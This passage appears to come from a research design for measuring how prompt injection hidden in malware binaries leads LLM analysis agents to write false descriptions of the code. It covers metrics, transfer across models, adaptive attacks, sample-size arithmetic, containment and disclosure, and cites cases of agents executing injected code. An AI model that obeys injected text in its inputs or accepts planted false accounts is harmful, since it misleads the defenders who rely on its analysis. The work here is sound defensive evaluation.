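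Automatic retries can hide these failures. Choi's software retried a failed request up to three times, which is sensible when a connection breaks. In a test of attacks, an agent that refuses once and then completes the task on a retry would look unaffected. Researchers should record the first response as well as the last.

An evaluation should also keep unclear answers in the total. If 20 of 96 reports are false and another ten are too garbled to classify, the attack's success rate lies between 21% and 31%. Leaving out the ten would give a single figure of 23% and hide the uncertainty.

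Finally, the log should list every function the agent opened, so that evaluators can tell whether an agent that accepted the false account had seen the code that contradicted it.

### Models, tools and attackers

The evaluation should cover attackers who know exactly which model and decompiler a company uses, and attackers who know neither. With four models, the researchers could build attacks on each one and test them on all four, giving four tests on the model used to build the attack and 12 tests of transfer to a different model. They can treat decompilers the same way, since text that fits within Ghidra's limit may appear differently in another tool.

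The programs used to develop an attack must also be different from those used to test it. Otherwise, the attack text may work only on the few programs it was developed on. Using test data during development is a form of data snooping. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* finds data snooping at least partly present in 73% of the papers it reviews. Santos-Grueiro avoided the problem in his tool experiments by setting aside four programs solely for developing the connections to the tools.

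The evaluation would also need to cover different agent designs. Santos-Grueiro cites experiments by Chang and colleagues in which injected text made GPT-4o-based agents execute code. The attack succeeded in 2–4% of cases with a single agent and in 72–80% with Magentic-One, which divides work among several agents. Chang and colleagues attribute the increase to retrieval, delegation and partial context. Agents also have only partial context when they analyze large programs, so a similar increase is possible there, but executing injected code is a different failure from accepting a false description.

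An evaluation should test at least a model that receives the decompiled code in one prompt, a single agent that chooses which functions to open, and a group of agents that share findings. It should run the two agent designs with both a fixed reading limit and a limit that grows with the program. If attacks succeed more often on larger programs only under the fixed limit, letting agents read more would be a practical defence.

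Any claim that a defence or a model is safe needs to be tested with adaptive attacks. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* recommends assuming an attacker who targets the specific system and, where possible, knows how it works. The testing also has to be a serious attempt to break the system, because a handful of failed attacks would be weak evidence that it can withstand a determined attacker. Pierazzi and colleagues produced thousands of Android apps that evaded a detector, taking only a few minutes per app on average.

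The researchers should report how many attempts the attacker made, how much computing time they took, what the attacker knew, and the success rate at several levels of effort. If each attempt independently had a 5% chance of finding a text that works, an attacker would succeed about 40% of the time with ten attempts and more than 99% of the time with a hundred. The researchers should also test the chosen text again in fresh runs, because the best result from a hundred attempts will be partly luck.

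Commercial models can change or disappear during a long study. Choi used model names that did not identify a fixed version, and he had to exclude two models from his main comparison after their provider withdrew them. The evaluation should therefore include at least one open-weight model that the researchers run themselves, at a stated precision, so that others can repeat that part of the work later.

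### Why system cards are only indirect evidence

Developers of leading models publish system cards, which describe a model's abilities and the results of its safety tests. These often include tests of prompt injection, for example on agents that browse the web or write software. A low attack success rate in such a test does not establish that the model would also resist injected text in a binary.

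The tests usually measure whether a model takes an action the attacker wants, such as sending private data, but a false-description attack needs no such action. A test based on commands would also have missed the main weakness that Choi and colleagues found in Gemini 2.5 Pro, its tendency to accept false accounts.

Even for harmful actions, results depend heavily on the set-up, as the gap between Santos-Grueiro's holdout and his tool workflow shows. A developer's test may also include safeguards that are missing when an analyst uses the model through a different application. Researchers can still use system cards to choose models that differ in their resistance to commands, and then test whether those differences carry over to false descriptions.

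### How many programs and runs

Estimating one success rate to within ten percentage points takes 96 independent programs, so estimating a separate rate for each of four size bands takes 384. With that many programs, the difference between two bands would still have a margin of error of about 14 points, because both rates are uncertain. Fitting a straight line through all four bands would reduce the margin for the change from smallest to largest only to about 13 points. Measuring the difference between any two bands to within ten points would take 192 programs in each band, or 768 in all.

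Growing the same 96 programs through all four sizes is more efficient for this purpose. If results for the same program at two sizes have a correlation of 0.6, the margin of error for the difference falls from 14 points to about 9. But the whole comparison then depends on 96 original programs, which also have to be unusually easy to modify. A study with enough money should use both methods, growing programs to measure the effect of size and testing naturally large ones to check that they give similar results.

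Running the same program several times adds less information than it seems to. For *n* programs with *m* runs each and a correlation of *ρ* between runs of the same program, the equivalent number of independent runs is

*nm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

With 96 programs, five runs each and a correlation of 0.6 between runs on the same program, the 480 runs provide about as much information as 141 independent runs. The next table shows the results of other choices for a success rate near 50%.

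| Programs | Runs per program | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 1 | 96 | 96 | 10.0 |
| 96 | 2 | 192 | 120 | 8.9 |
| 96 | 5 | 480 | 141 | 8.2 |
| 96 | 20 | 1,920 | 155 | 7.9 |
| 480 | 1 | 480 | 480 | 4.5 |

If results from runs on the same program have an assumed correlation of 0.6, repeating runs on 96 programs can never provide more information than 160 independent runs. Treating the 480 repeated runs as independent would wrongly give a margin of error of 4.5 points instead of 8.2. New programs are a better use of money when they are available, but some repeats are still necessary to show whether an attack works reliably on a few programs or occasionally on all of them. A pilot study should replace the assumed correlation with a measured value.

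The researchers also need extra candidates to replace programs that the agent misreads even without an attack. Suppose the agent correctly analyses 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% of clean programs in the four size bands, from smallest to largest. The researchers would then need about 757 candidates to get 96 suitable programs in each band, with 320 of those candidates in the largest band.

After selecting the programs, the researchers need fresh clean runs for the comparison, because some programs will have passed the selection by luck. They should also report the result for all the candidates.

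Testing 384 programs in three builds with five repeats takes 5,760 runs for each combination of model, decompiler and agent design. Four models, two decompilers and two agent designs make 16 combinations, or 92,160 runs. At $3 a run, the lower spending limit that Benkraouda and colleagues used for their puzzles, this would cost about $276,000, and large programs could easily cost more. If only one combination gets five repeats and the other 15 get a single run per build of each program, the total falls to 23,040 runs and about $69,000. Building the attacks would cost extra.

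Testing so many combinations also makes chance findings more likely. Sixteen combinations and four size bands give 64 success rates, and about three of their 95% confidence intervals would be expected to miss the true value. Before collecting any results, the researchers should choose one main comparison and register it publicly. Choi fixed the plan for his tests of altered evidence before he looked at the results, but did not register it with an outside body, so readers have only his statement that he did so.

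### Containing malware and publishing the results

A study of static analysis needs to run malware only to check that the builds behave alike. The agent should still work on an isolated machine, since with command-line access it might run the file by mistake or because of the injected text.

Rossow and colleagues say researchers should at least redirect spam and attempts to infect other machines, and suppress attacks that flood a target with traffic. In their experiments, they sent harmful traffic to decoy machines, limited bandwidth and the number of connections, and monitored the system for breaches. They let the malware use other internet services so it could contact its operators. Choi restored a virtual machine to a known state before each run, observed the program for 60 seconds and used simulated network services.

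Real internet access makes the malware's behaviour more realistic but puts other people at greater risk. Simulated services are better for comparing two builds, as long as the original still shows its malicious behaviour when using them. Some malware won't. Rossow and colleagues saw spam programs stop when a local server accepted all their messages.

Researchers should describe whatever containment method they choose. In the survey by Rossow and colleagues, 71% of the papers for which containment was relevant did not mention it.

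Malware containing a prompt injection needs stricter handling than ordinary samples because it may evade systems that would have caught the original. Researchers should store it encrypted and keep it off public scanning websites, which may share uploaded files. They should also get the provider's permission before sending malicious code to a commercial model. Otherwise the provider might block the account partway through the study, and the resulting refusals would look like an effect of the attack.

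Other researchers need enough detail to check the evaluation's results, but publishing a collection of working injected texts would also help attackers. Pierazzi and colleagues shared their code and data with other researchers through a private repository, and the same arrangement would suit this evaluation. Crawford and colleagues have already published the general method, so withholding it would achieve little. Effective texts, the search settings used to find them, and injected malware are more sensitive. The makers of the affected models and tools should receive these before the results are published.

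Most of the remaining material can be public, including the clean and control builds of harmless programs, the scoring rules, the versions of every model and tool, and the result of each run. For malware, the researchers can publish file fingerprints, family names and the date they analysed each file. Rossow and colleagues surveyed 36 papers and found that only 11% specified exactly which malware was used and when.

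Botacin (2023), in *Why Is Our Security Research Failing?*, notes that confidentiality agreements keep many data sets private and that malware analyses may become impossible to repeat when defenders take over the servers the malware contacts. Saving the decompiler output and the agent's complete logs would let approved researchers rescore the results even after a server or commercial model is no longer available. Public versions of the logs should omit the injected text.

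### What different results would mean

The researchers should decide before they begin what counts as a large or negligible effect. For example, they might call an attack effective in a size band if it raises the rate of the specific false report by at least 20 percentage points over the control, and its effect negligible if the increase is below five points. In both cases, the whole confidence interval for the increase should lie on the correct side of the limit.

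| Pattern of results | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Effective in all four bands, on real malware, with models and decompilers not used to build the attack | Broad applicability |
| Effective in every band, but only after the attacker rebuilds the text for each model | Broad for attackers who can test against the target, limited for others |
| Effective only on small programs, certain models or agents with a fixed reading limit | Limited to those conditions |
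| Negligible in every band, although the text reached the model, the agents understood the clean programs and adaptive attacks were tried | No applicability at the tested level of effort |
| Text seldom reaches the model | The tools block this attack, but the model's resistance remains unknown |
| Agents misread most clean programs of a given size | No firm conclusion about attacks at that size |

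These conclusions rest on the specific false report because the floor effect makes the number of missed files a poor measure of the attack. If agents miss just as much large malware without the injected text, the attacker gains nothing from adding it, but the organisation still has undetected malware.

Showing that an attack has no effect takes more data than showing that it works. If 34 of 96 programs produce the false report and the control produces none, the lower end of the 95% interval is about 27%, above the 20-point limit. If none of the 96 produces the false report, the true success rate could still be as high as 3.8%. A single success would raise that upper limit to 5.7%, which is too high to call the effect negligible.

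A success rate of 3.8% may also matter more than it appears to, because an attacker who sent 100 different programs to a company would have about a 98% chance of misleading its agent at least once, if the results were independent. An evaluation that concludes "no applicability" should therefore always report the highest success rate consistent with its data.
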